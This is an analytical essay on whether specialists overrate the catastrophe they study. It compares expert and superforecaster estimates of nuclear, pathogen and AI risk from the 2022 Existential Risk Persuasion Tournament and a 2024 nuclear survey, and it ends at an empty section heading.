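# Do specialists overrate the catastrophe they study? Nuclear, biological, climate and AI risk compared

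## What the claim says and what would count as overrating

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk estimate the chance that a disaster will kill a large share of humanity, or all of it. They mostly study nuclear war, engineered pandemics (outbreaks of a pathogen altered to spread more easily or kill more often), climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). None of these has ever killed a tenth of humanity, so the estimates rest on judgement at least as much as on data.

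People who specialize in one of these hazards often give it a higher probability than others do. One explanation is that each field attracts people who were already alarmed by its hazard. Someone who thought nuclear war was unlikely, for example, would probably have chosen a different career. If every field recruits this way, every field's estimates may be too high.

A specialist here is someone whom a study's organisers recruited for knowledge of the hazard in question, and an outsider is anyone else who answers the same question. The strong form of the claim is that every specialist community rates its own hazard as more probable than the evidence warrants. The measurable form is that the specialists' typical answer is higher than the outsiders'. A survey can settle the measurable form, but settling the strong form also requires knowing what probability the evidence warrants, which nobody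 does.

Suppose a survey finds that specialists put a hazard at 6% and outsiders put it at 1%. The specialists overrate the hazard sixfold if the evidence warrants 1%, but the outsiders underrate it sixfold if the evidence warrants 6%. At 3%, the specialists are too high and the outsiders too low. At 10%, both are too low, though the specialists are closer. The survey results would be the same in all four cases, so they cannot show whether the specialists overrate the hazard. Even perfect agreement would not show that the specialists are right, since outsiders may have borrowed their numbers.

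The specialists could be right because they know more. A virologist, for example, has heard of techniques and laboratory accidents that most people have not. Outsiders could also be biased, most obviously if they assume that what has never happened hardly can. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) proposed a less obvious reason why estimates might be too low. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes from how often such events have happened, but a disaster that leaves no observers goes unrecorded, so the observed frequency would understate the true one. The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record misleads in this way. This dispute matters little for the hazards compared here, because there is hardly any record of engineered pathogens or advanced AI to misread, and a disaster that killed a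 tenth of humanity would leave plenty of survivors to record it.

### Hindsight and evidence

An estimate is "above what the evidence warrants" if it was too high given the evidence at the time, however large the danger turned out to be. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with the overpopulation scare of the 1960s and 1970s. Many serious people feared a near-term collapse, but in hindsight the danger was not a major one. Someone who first met the idea in *The Population Bomb*, and saw how many experts took it seriously, might still have been reasonable to give it a 10% chance of being a major risk.

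Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a hazard is deadly, and that full information would settle the matter. There is then a 90% chance that their credence falls to zero and a 10% chance that it rises to one, for an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the same as their starting credence. The earlier worry will look excessive nine times out of ten, even though the 10% credence was not mistaken. So a list of past scares that came to nothing does not, on its own, show that the people who raised them overrated the risk.

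A flaw in the method behind a number is better evidence of overrating, and it can be found long before the outcome is known. A chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, first published in 2020, reviews the methods researchers use to quantify existential risk. It reports that people in the field often keep citing claims based on poor applications of these methods, even where more robust estimates exist. This does not show a bias in one direction, because a badly founded figure may also be too low.

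### Terms

*In Search of a Methodology to Study Existential Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2022) lists precise definitions among the field's unsolved problems. Many apparent disagreements about catastrophe come from people answering different questions, so the terms below keep one meaning throughout, except where a study defines them differently.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | With 8 billion people alive, more than 800 million deaths |
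| Extinction | A fall of the human population below 5,000 | A war that killed 99% of 8 billion people would leave 80 million, far above the line |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's potential | A worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow |
| Median | The middle answer, once all answers stand in order of size | Answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 90% have a median of 5% and a mean of almost 24% |
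| Order of magnitude | A factor of ten | 0.1% and 1% lie one order of magnitude apart |
| Gap ratio | The specialists' median divided by a named outsider group's median for the same question | 6% against 1% gives a gap ratio of 6 |
| Risk budget | A table that splits the total probability of catastrophe or extinction among its causes | A 10% total: 6% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, 1% from everything else |

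These thresholds are high. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a hypothetical great-power war in the 2030s, fought with biological and nuclear weapons, that kills at least 600 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. With 600 million dead, that war would not count as a catastrophe. The extinction threshold comes from a 2022 tournament that put the same questions to several groups. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's commentary on the results at Astral Codex Ten, explains that so few disasters would meet it because people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war, and probably any nuclear winter that followed.

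The same commentary also misstates what one estimate measures. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord for a 16% chance of extinction by 2100, and calls this 16 times the figure of one group in the tournament and about two and a half times that of another. But Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice* (2020), is for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which is a broader outcome than extinction and a longer period. Some unknown part of the sixteenfold gap therefore comes from comparing answers to different questions.

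A gap ratio can also rank disagreements differently from a plain difference. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a summary of the tournament's results by its organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster (a forecaster with a proven record of accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years) gave 9% and 1%. The groups differ more over catastrophe in percentage points (11 against 5), but more over extinction as a ratio (6 against 2.2). Ratios also change a lot with small changes in a number near zero. If that 1% stood for a value between 0.5% and 1.5%, the gap ratio would be between 12 and 4. These medians only illustrate the arithmetic. They don't test whether people overrate the hazard they study, because they cover all causes together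 and nobody is a specialist in every hazard.

### Which outsiders

Whether specialists appear to overrate a risk can depend on which outsiders they are compared with. Superforecasters are the natural comparison because they are the only outsiders here whom researchers select for measured accuracy. But their record comes from short-range questions, few of which require distinguishing a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. Karger and colleagues think it is risky to ask anyone, including experienced professionals, to estimate existential risk without first giving them practice with probabilities below 1%.

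Specialists can also be compared with experts on other hazards. Nuclear and AI specialists have both chosen careers studying disaster, so if AI specialists rate AI risk higher than nuclear specialists do, general pessimism is unlikely to explain the difference. Rivalry might explain it, since the two fields compete for some of the same money and attention.

Generalist risk researchers, who study the whole range of hazards as Ord does, are a poor check on specialists' alarm, because believing that the total risk is high is a good reason to take up the subject. The tournament experts put extinction at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%, a gap ratio of 6 that makes the experts look pessimistic. Measured against Ord's 16%, the experts' ratio is about 0.4, which makes them look complacent. The definitions don't match, but even allowing for that, 0.4 is far below 6. Members of the public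 are not self-selected for alarm about the hazard, but many of them will have no number in mind until an interviewer asks for one, and their answers may depend a good deal on the wording.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Forecasting researchers normally settle such disputes by scoring forecasts against what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and over many questions forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

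The rule fails for extinction by 2100 for three reasons. The answer will come about seventy-five years too late to be useful. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. And if humanity survives, people in 2101 will still learn very little, because telling 6% from 1% takes many comparable cases and they will have only one. A forecaster who had said 6% would score 0.0036 and one who had said 1% would score 0.0001, on a scale that runs to 1. Survival has a probability of 94% under the first estimate and 99% under the second, so it would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05.

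Researchers have three substitutes for the missing score, though none replaces it. One is to score the same people on questions that resolve soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 169 participants of the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Neither side can therefore claim greater authority because of a better recent record. Near-term accuracy also may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because questions that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance and the relevant ones may take decades. Their partial remedy is to group short-range questions into clusters of early warning signs. Each sign is closely linked to the distant outcome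 but only loosely to the other signs, so each adds information.

Their more novel remedy is reciprocal scoring. The organisers divide highly accurate forecasters at random into teams and reward each team for predicting the median of the other's judgements. Forecasters then get feedback within days, even on a question about engineered pandemics over the next 25 years. Teams might try to win by colluding or by guessing a conventional figure, so Karger and colleagues look for rules under which teams can score well only by working carefully on the question itself. They report that these scores closely track real accuracy where both can be measured, at least in the short run, but they advise treating the method as an imperfect proxy.

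The proxy is weak here because two teams that share a bias will predict each other well and both score highly. Reciprocal scoring can reduce carelessness and noise, but it has no obvious way to expose an error that all the forecasters share. The strong form of the claim is that specialists share such an error.

The remaining method is comparison across groups, which most of the evidence depends on. It can show which groups differ and by how much, but not which is right. A pattern across several hazards may still make some explanations of the gap more believable than others.

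### The worry in 2011, and a reply

People raised this worry well before anyone had run such comparisons. On 4 November 2011 a user called bentarm posted *Selection Effects in estimates of Global Catastrophic Risk* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. Staff at the Singularity Institute, the non-profit where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on AI risk, thought it quite likely that an unfriendly AI would destroy the world. The people behind the website nuclearrisk.org, including the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, estimated that nuclear war was the most likely way for an American under 40 to die in the coming year. Bentarm thought both groups deserved a hearing as experts, but wrote that each had become expert in its hazard because it already thought that hazard was the greater one, and asked whether anyone could correct for this.

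One reader's reply first disputes the biography, saying that Yudkowsky went into AI to hasten the arrival of superintelligence and only later concluded that it was dangerous. If so, prior alarm cannot explain why he entered the field. His alarm may still explain why the forum was listening to him, since an AI researcher who had looked into the danger and found little would have attracted less notice.

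The reply's rule is to judge the arguments themselves if you can, and otherwise to ask how likely the warnings would be if the risk were low. Hellman's 2009 estimate is an example of an argument that readers can judge directly. He multiplied three numbers: a 6% yearly rate of events that might start a crisis, a 33% chance that such an event grows into a major crisis, and a 10% to 50% chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. The product is roughly 0.2% to 1% a year. A reader who knows nothing about Hellman's motives can still see that the last factor contributes most of the uncertainty, and can substitute another value.

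The reply's own argument about AI is harder to turn into a number. It is that AI is safe only if humans can't build a superintelligence, or if any superintelligence they build ends up with a morality friendly to humans, and that nobody can be highly confident of either. Even if we accept this, it only rules out great confidence in safety, so a person who puts the danger at 5% and a person who puts it at 60% can both agree with it.

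The second half of the rule applies Bayes' theorem. Suppose someone starts with a 5% credence that a risk is high, and is sure that experts would sound the alarm if it were. If there is an 80% chance that somebody would raise the same alarm about a low risk, hearing it lifts the credence only to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8), about 6%. If that chance were 20%, the credence would rise to about 21%. According to the reply, false alarms are common because someone will always try to make a living by crying wolf, but the question is how likely such a person would be to also build a whole community devoted to clearer thinking, as Yudkowsky had done. Building that community is decent evidence against fraud, but it does little to rule out sincere error, and bentarm was worried about sincere people.

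### Two conclusions in dispute

Some people who suspect that specialists overrate their hazards see this as a reason to doubt the estimates for AI in particular, which ranks first in Ord's risk estimates and several others. Others would discount every expert-based estimate equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

The case for singling out AI usually starts from how little evidence there is. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* observes that people tend to worry more about hazards that are harder to analyse. Climate researchers have tested models and well-defined quantities such as temperature, while the argument about AI relies on rough analogies and contested notions like "intelligence". In a reply to a comment, the essay's author compares two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays. The first has a model number, so a player can call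 the manufacturer and will most likely learn that it never pays. The second has no markings, so its chance stays at 10%. The player is then right to prefer the second machine, although nothing about it suggests that it pays, and AI might top the list of hazards for the same reason.

This explains AI's place without implying that anyone has made a mistake, and the essay explicitly states that the extra worry can be rational. But its starting figure of 10% is open to challenge. One commenter objected that many ideas sound threatening at first and that about 99% of them would later shrink to a risk of 1% or so. If the remaining 1% turned out to be certain doom, the right initial credence would be 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 2%. The author answered that the 10% applied only to the few most plausible hazards.

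The invented risk budget in the table above, with AI at 6% and engineered pandemics at 3%, illustrates the argument that the bias cancels out. If both sets of specialists overrate their hazard by a factor of 3, the corrected figures are 2% and 1%. The total falls, but AI stays first. If AI specialists overrate theirs by a factor of 6 and pandemic specialists by a factor of 1.5, the corrected figures are 1% and 2%, and the order flips. In this example, AI loses first place only if its specialists' factor is more than twice that of the pandemic specialists, so a bias that all specialists share equally could not change the order, however large it was.

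## The 2022 tournament that put the same questions to several groups

Forecasts from different groups can only be compared if the groups answer identical questions at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers also wanted to see whether argument would bring the participants' views closer together. They hoped that the experts' knowledge of the hazards and the superforecasters' skill with probabilities would combine to produce estimates both groups could accept.

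### How it worked

The organisers found the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting tournaments. Each had either earned the label in a 2015 study or finished near the top of the company's later short-range tournaments. To find experts, the organisers wrote to groups working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently assessed their publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and the organisers accepted 80: 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate change and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. (The published results count 13 nuclear and 14 biorisk experts.) Experts are specialists only on their own hazard, so the AI experts, for example, are outsiders on the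 nuclear questions.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions in teams and jointly summarized the best arguments for higher and lower figures. Superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments only after months of work. Except for the pathogen questions, the medians below come from the final stage, when participants had been able to see and debate each other's forecasts.

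The tournament offered cash prizes for persuasive reasoning and accurate predictions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that the organisers used reciprocal scoring for all questions about years after 2030, which meant each participant had to predict how the other superforecasters and experts would answer. Participants therefore had no financial reason either to distort their own forecasts for 2100 or to get them right. According to Astral Codex Ten, at some point one has to trust that people with good track records will give their honest impressions.

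Nine climate experts took part, and the groups broadly agreed in their forecasts of the extent of warming. But the organisers asked no question about a climate catastrophe, so the tournament cannot show whether climate specialists rate the chance of one higher than outsiders do.

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the AI figures are now four years old and predate most of what people know about modern AI. The institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly kept their forecasts. Estimates moved more on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where the probability given to an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023. The Astral Codex Ten commentary notes that a rise by the same factor would take the tournament's superforecasters from about 2%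 to 5%, but its author doubts that they would move that far. If they did, and the AI specialists' estimate stayed the same, the ratio of the specialists' estimate to the superforecasters' would fall by more than half.

### The medians for 2100

In the table below, the pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the AI figures from Hadshar, and the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute. "Natural" pathogens are those that have not been genetically engineered.

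| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
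| Extinction from natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

The specialists gave the higher figure in seven of the eight rows, so the measurable form of the claim holds for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens when specialists are compared with superforecasters. The exception is catastrophe from natural pathogens, a hazard with centuries of records. Astral Codex Ten argues that this is a general pattern, in which both groups used past data sensibly where it existed and disagreed about things that had never happened.

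The gap ratios for extinction from AI and from nuclear weapons are almost the same, which looks like evidence that both fields exaggerate by a similar factor. But the disagreements are not about the same thing. Extinction would almost always involve a catastrophe on the way, so an extinction forecast is roughly the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it goes on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the medians gives a crude estimate of the second number. (It is crude because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.)

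The superforecasters' figures imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction (0.074/4), compared with about 7% for the specialists' figures (0.55/8). The gap ratio is 7.4 because the specialists rated a catastrophe as 2 times more likely to happen and, if it did, 3.7 times more likely to kill almost everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly suggests that the groups may disagree more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict.

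For AI, the implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for specialists, a factor of 1.4. Nearly all of their disagreement is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. For engineered pathogens, they disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction. Superforecasters' medians imply that about 1 in 80 would, and specialists' medians imply 1 in 3. A single habit of inflating one's own hazard could produce all of this, but that explanation is less natural than it seems from the extinction ratios for AI and nuclear weapons alone.

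The near match between AI and nuclear weapons also depends on the date. For extinction by 2050, AI specialists gave 1.1% against the superforecasters' 0.03%, a ratio of 37, while nuclear specialists gave 0.12% against 0.01%, a ratio of 12. For 2030 the ratios are 200 and 20, but the superforecasters' medians for that year are one in a million for AI and one in 100,000 for nuclear weapons, and probably nobody can tell such small probabilities apart. On the catastrophe questions, where the probabilities are larger, the nuclear ratio stays close to 2 for 2030, 2050 and 2100, while the AI ratio falls from 35 to about 7 and then to 5.6. The AI ratio may fall because AI specialists expect powerful AI sooner than superforecasters do, which would matter most for the earliest date. AI specialists differ from superforecasters by more than nuclear specialists do on every one of these questions, though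 only slightly on extinction by 2100.

The risks rank differently when the gaps are measured in percentage points. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes experts and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The specialists' medians match this description for extinction, where the nuclear gap is about half a percentage point. But for catastrophe, the gap is smaller for engineered pathogens (2.2 points) than for nuclear weapons (4 points).

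### Comparing specialists with other outsiders

So far the outsiders have all been superforecasters. For the nuclear questions, the Forecasting Research Institute also published median forecasts for experts on other hazards, generalist risk researchers and members of the public.

| Group | People | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Specialists' gap ratio | Nuclear extinction by 2100 | Specialists' gap ratio |
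|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 13 | 8% | – | 0.55% | – |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 2 | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Experts on other hazards | 44–45 | 8% | 1 | 0.19% | 2.9 |
| Generalist risk researchers | 14–15 | 7.24% | 1.1 | 0.7% | 0.8 |
| Members of the public | 478 | 10% | 0.8 | 2% | 0.3 |

Nuclear specialists thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than superforecasters did, but for the latest date, experts on other hazards gave exactly the same figure as the specialists. For the earlier dates, those experts were slightly more worried than the specialists, giving 1.4% against 1% for 2030 and 4% against 3.4% for 2050. These forecasts therefore don't show that nuclear specialists are biased towards their own hazard. Whatever makes them more worried than the superforecasters also affects people who study AI and pandemics.

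Nuclear specialists do stand out on extinction. They gave 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' figure. Experts on other hazards gave 0.19%, already about 2.6 times the superforecasters' figure, so only the remaining factor of 2.9 could be due to the specialists' attachment to their own field. It could equally be due to their knowing more about nuclear winter. The generalists gave a higher figure than the nuclear specialists.

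The same comparison would be even more useful for AI, where the charge of overrating matters most. But Hadshar compares the AI specialists only with superforecasters, so those figures can't distinguish a bias towards one's own hazard from whatever makes experts in general more worried.

Williams reports that every group, including the experts on other hazards, considered pathogens less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction. If so, the experts on other hazards, who put nuclear extinction at 0.19%, must have put extinction from pathogens lower than that, and the biorisk specialists' 1% is more than five times as high. That would be a larger gap between specialists and other experts than the one for nuclear weapons. But I would not rely on this bound, because the reported ranking does not fit all the published medians. The biorisk specialists' 1% for pathogens is higher than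 the nuclear specialists' 0.55% for nuclear weapons.

There is also some indirect evidence about AI. In surveys before and after the tournament, participants divided imaginary resources among the hazards: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on catastrophic risk. Hadshar reports that experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the final survey the superforecasters gave the largest part of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second. Fewer than half of the experts were AI specialists, and the organisers had not recruited the superforecasters for any knowledge of AI, so AI specialists were not the only people who gave it priority. But people can favour AI because they think it is underfunded, even if they consider another hazard more probable.

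### Were the same people worried about everything?

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that forecasts were highly correlated across hazards, so participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This fits the nuclear catastrophe results and suggests that some people are more pessimistic than others about disasters of all kinds.

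Factors other than pessimism could also explain the correlation. Forecasters who gave high estimates named bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways an AI might kill people, so someone who expects dangerous AI has a reason to expect more pandemics and nuclear wars too. People may also use small numbers differently. Two people with much the same view of a very unlikely danger might write 1% and 0.001%. These habits would carry over from one question to the next and produce a correlation even among equally pessimistic people.

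The correlation is also consistent with own-field bias on top of general pessimism. An AI expert might put AI at 10% and nuclear weapons at 5%, a nuclear expert might do the reverse, and a superforecaster might put both at 1%. In that group, people who give a high estimate for one hazard also give a fairly high one for the other, yet each expert rates their own hazard twice as high as the other expert does. Detecting this bias requires comparing experts with other experts on each hazard, as in the nuclear table.

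### How far the samples can be trusted

The groups of specialists were small. If the 13 nuclear specialists were a random sample of their field, an interval with at least 95% confidence of containing the field's median answer would have to run from their third-lowest answer to their third-highest. With seven people, it would have to run from the lowest answer to the highest.

The table's pathogen figures come from only 7 biorisk specialists and 73 superforecasters. Williams explains that the organisers kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because they worried that discussion might give dangerous ideas to the wrong people. Participants instead answered these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussing them or writing down their reasons. The table uses the second survey; 14 biorisk specialists and 89 superforecasters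 had completed the first.

Between the June and October surveys, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while the specialists' rose slightly. So the gap ratio of 100, by far the largest in the table, must have been closer to 10 in June. Dropouts don't explain the change, since it also appears among the people who completed both surveys. A ratio that changes this much in four months is not a stable measure of anyone's bias.

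The main tournament included a question, which participants could discuss, about pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The biorisk specialists gave probabilities of 10.25% for engineered pathogens and 8.14% for natural ones, compared with the superforecasters' 4% and 3.63%. The specialists' estimates were therefore about 2.6 and 2.2 times as high, much smaller ratios than for extinction. Since the specialists were also more worried about natural pathogens here, their lower figure for a natural catastrophe in the first table may just be noise from a very small sample.

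A larger sample recruited in the same way would still have a selection effect. The biorisk group included eight graduate students and one professor. Williams said that the organisers had found some of them through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and through organisations working on existential risk, and that the group was probably more concerned about catastrophe than, say, people at a global health security conference. The specialists' medians may therefore reflect the views of people who came to pathogens through an interest in extinction more than those of the biosecurity profession.

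Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members prioritize extinction risk, especially from AI. A commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the movement's forum, noted that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had also worked more than 200 hours on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between specialists and superforecasters could therefore reflect whether they belonged to one social network.

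This explanation works better for AI than for nuclear weapons. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* wrote that people in effective altruism usually consider nuclear war a fairly minor extinction risk. Ord, a prominent member of the movement, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%, while the tournament's nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction alone at 0.55%. If the movement's views had shaped the specialists' answers, their estimate would probably have been lower.

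### Effort and wording

Some participants thought the forecasts were less reliable than the tournament's design would suggest. Astral Codex Ten quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He met only a fraction of the 169 participants, but he did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he dealt with. If his experience was typical, the AI "specialists" were less specialized than the word implies, and their forecasts of 12% and 3% may be a poor guide to what leading AI researchers believed.

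Other participants complained online about careless answers. One recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Using the median protects well against a few absurd answers in a group of 88, less well in a group of 13, and not at all against a general lack of effort.

A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* said that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out of the tournament. The medians for nuclear catastrophe still include 73 of the 80 experts, so many of those answers appear to have come from people who left before the final discussions. The commenter also suspected that the experts who joined such an odd and time-consuming project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more receptive to arguments about extinction. This is a guess,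 because nobody measured the participants' personalities, but such a selection effect would operate even within a single field.

A more serious problem is that the public's answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to 1 in 15 million according to *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, or 1 in 30 million according to another account. Either figure is about a million times lower. The public's 2% for nuclear extinction therefore can't show that nuclear specialists are complacent, because a different form of the question might have produced an answer far below the specialists' own.

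Nobody has run the same experiment on the specialists or the superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect on both groups, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the specialists' by a factor of 10,000, the wording would have affected both groups far less than it affected the public, but the ratio between the two groups' answers would still shrink tenfold.

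The background material may have influenced the AI forecasts in a similar way. Participants received a list of seven earlier forecasts and surveys on AI risk, and one reader of the tournament report noticed that four of the seven gave exactly 5%. Unsure participants might have stayed close to that number. But both groups saw the list, so it can explain the gap only if specialists relied on it more.

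### Four months of argument

Few participants, even among the most active, had changed their minds by the end. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. This is surprising if the gap comes mainly from knowledge, because specialists who know something important that superforecasters don't should be able to tell them, and four months and a cash prize for persuasion would seem to be enough.

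Their explanation is that people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong, as with a forecast for 2100. As evidence, they note that participants strongly convinced of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

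I find the first piece of evidence weaker than the second. An unbiased person who believes that AI will become dangerous only after several decades would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Overestimating how worried the other participants were is harder to excuse, because anyone could have learned their views by listening. But misjudging other people's worry does not make someone wrong about AI, and the lack of feedback affects sceptics as much as believers.

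Another possible explanation is that many participants never debated the points they disagreed on. McCluskey thought the organisers had included too many questions. There were 59, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few points that divided people, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability. He also found that many superforecasters took recent progress in AI for hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

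Others who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* had similar experiences. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, and often waited so long for a teammate's response, more than a week, that they had forgotten the details. Their team was a dozen mostly anonymous users, and many of the notes looked hastily written. Another participant wanted to set up calls because comment threads did not let them get to the bottom of disagreements. If such experiences were common, the failure to converge shows that this format didn't transfer knowledge, but we can't infer from it whether the specialists had any to transfer.

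### The people who predicted others best

Among both superforecasters and experts, the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risk estimates. Hadshar gives separate medians for the top fifth of each group on this measure, called the reciprocal score. These subgroups contained 16 superforecasters and 5 AI specialists. Their median estimates for AI catastrophe by 2100 were 1.82% and 3%, respectively, and for extinction they were 0.088% and 0.24%. The specialists' median was therefore 1.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 2.7 times for extinction, compared with 5.6 and 7.9 times in the full groups. The five specialists' median for extinction was also lower than the median for all the superforecasters.

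If reciprocal scores track accuracy about the distant future as well as the near future, this is the best evidence in the tournament that AI specialists as a whole overrate AI risk. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage may have little to do with judgement. They scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

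The link between high scores and low estimates could also arise without any skill. People often assume that others think roughly as they do. More than half of the participants were superforecasters, and most of them gave low figures for extinction. A participant who thought the risk was low and expected others to agree would have predicted most of the field quite well, while an equally thoughtful participant who gave a high estimate and expected agreement would have made larger errors.

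## Nuclear war: specialists and outsiders

The tournament's nuclear figures came from only 13 specialists, and its organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. A later survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), drew more widely on the nuclear policy profession. It collected forecasts from 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters, and put a shorter version of the questions to 401 members of the American public.

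To find specialists, the researchers searched the staff pages of think tanks, universities and nuclear safety authorities, and emailed 514 people. They also asked people to nominate two colleagues who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would not. Specialists needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Most came from universities and think tanks, and very few from eastern Europe or East Asia. The median specialist or superforecaster spent nine hours on the two surveys, which ran between March and August 2024.

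The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. That is about 0.1% of humanity, one-eightieth of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers | Specialists' gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | – |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 5 |
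| Members of the public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5 |

The gap between specialists and superforecasters is larger here than in the tournament, where it was twofold for nuclear catastrophe, even though the specialists here were more typical of their profession than those in the tournament. Recruitment through existential-risk circles therefore can't be the main reason for the gap.

The exact ratio is less certain. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Any war that did so would also kill 10 million people, so at the same yearly rate, their forecast implies at least a 1.4% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045. The superforecasters of 2024 gave that outcome a 1% chance. Using 1.4% instead would reduce the ratio to about 3.6, and it could be lower still.

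The gap also depends on who the outsiders are. Williams and colleagues cite a 1997 survey in which 11 nuclear specialists gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. The 23 non-specialists, who followed current affairs but had no training in the subject, gave 30%.

Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), a seminar announcement, describes an article that uses the same 10-million threshold and also gives a median specialist estimate of 5%. The article appears to report the same survey, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

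### Which events they disagree about

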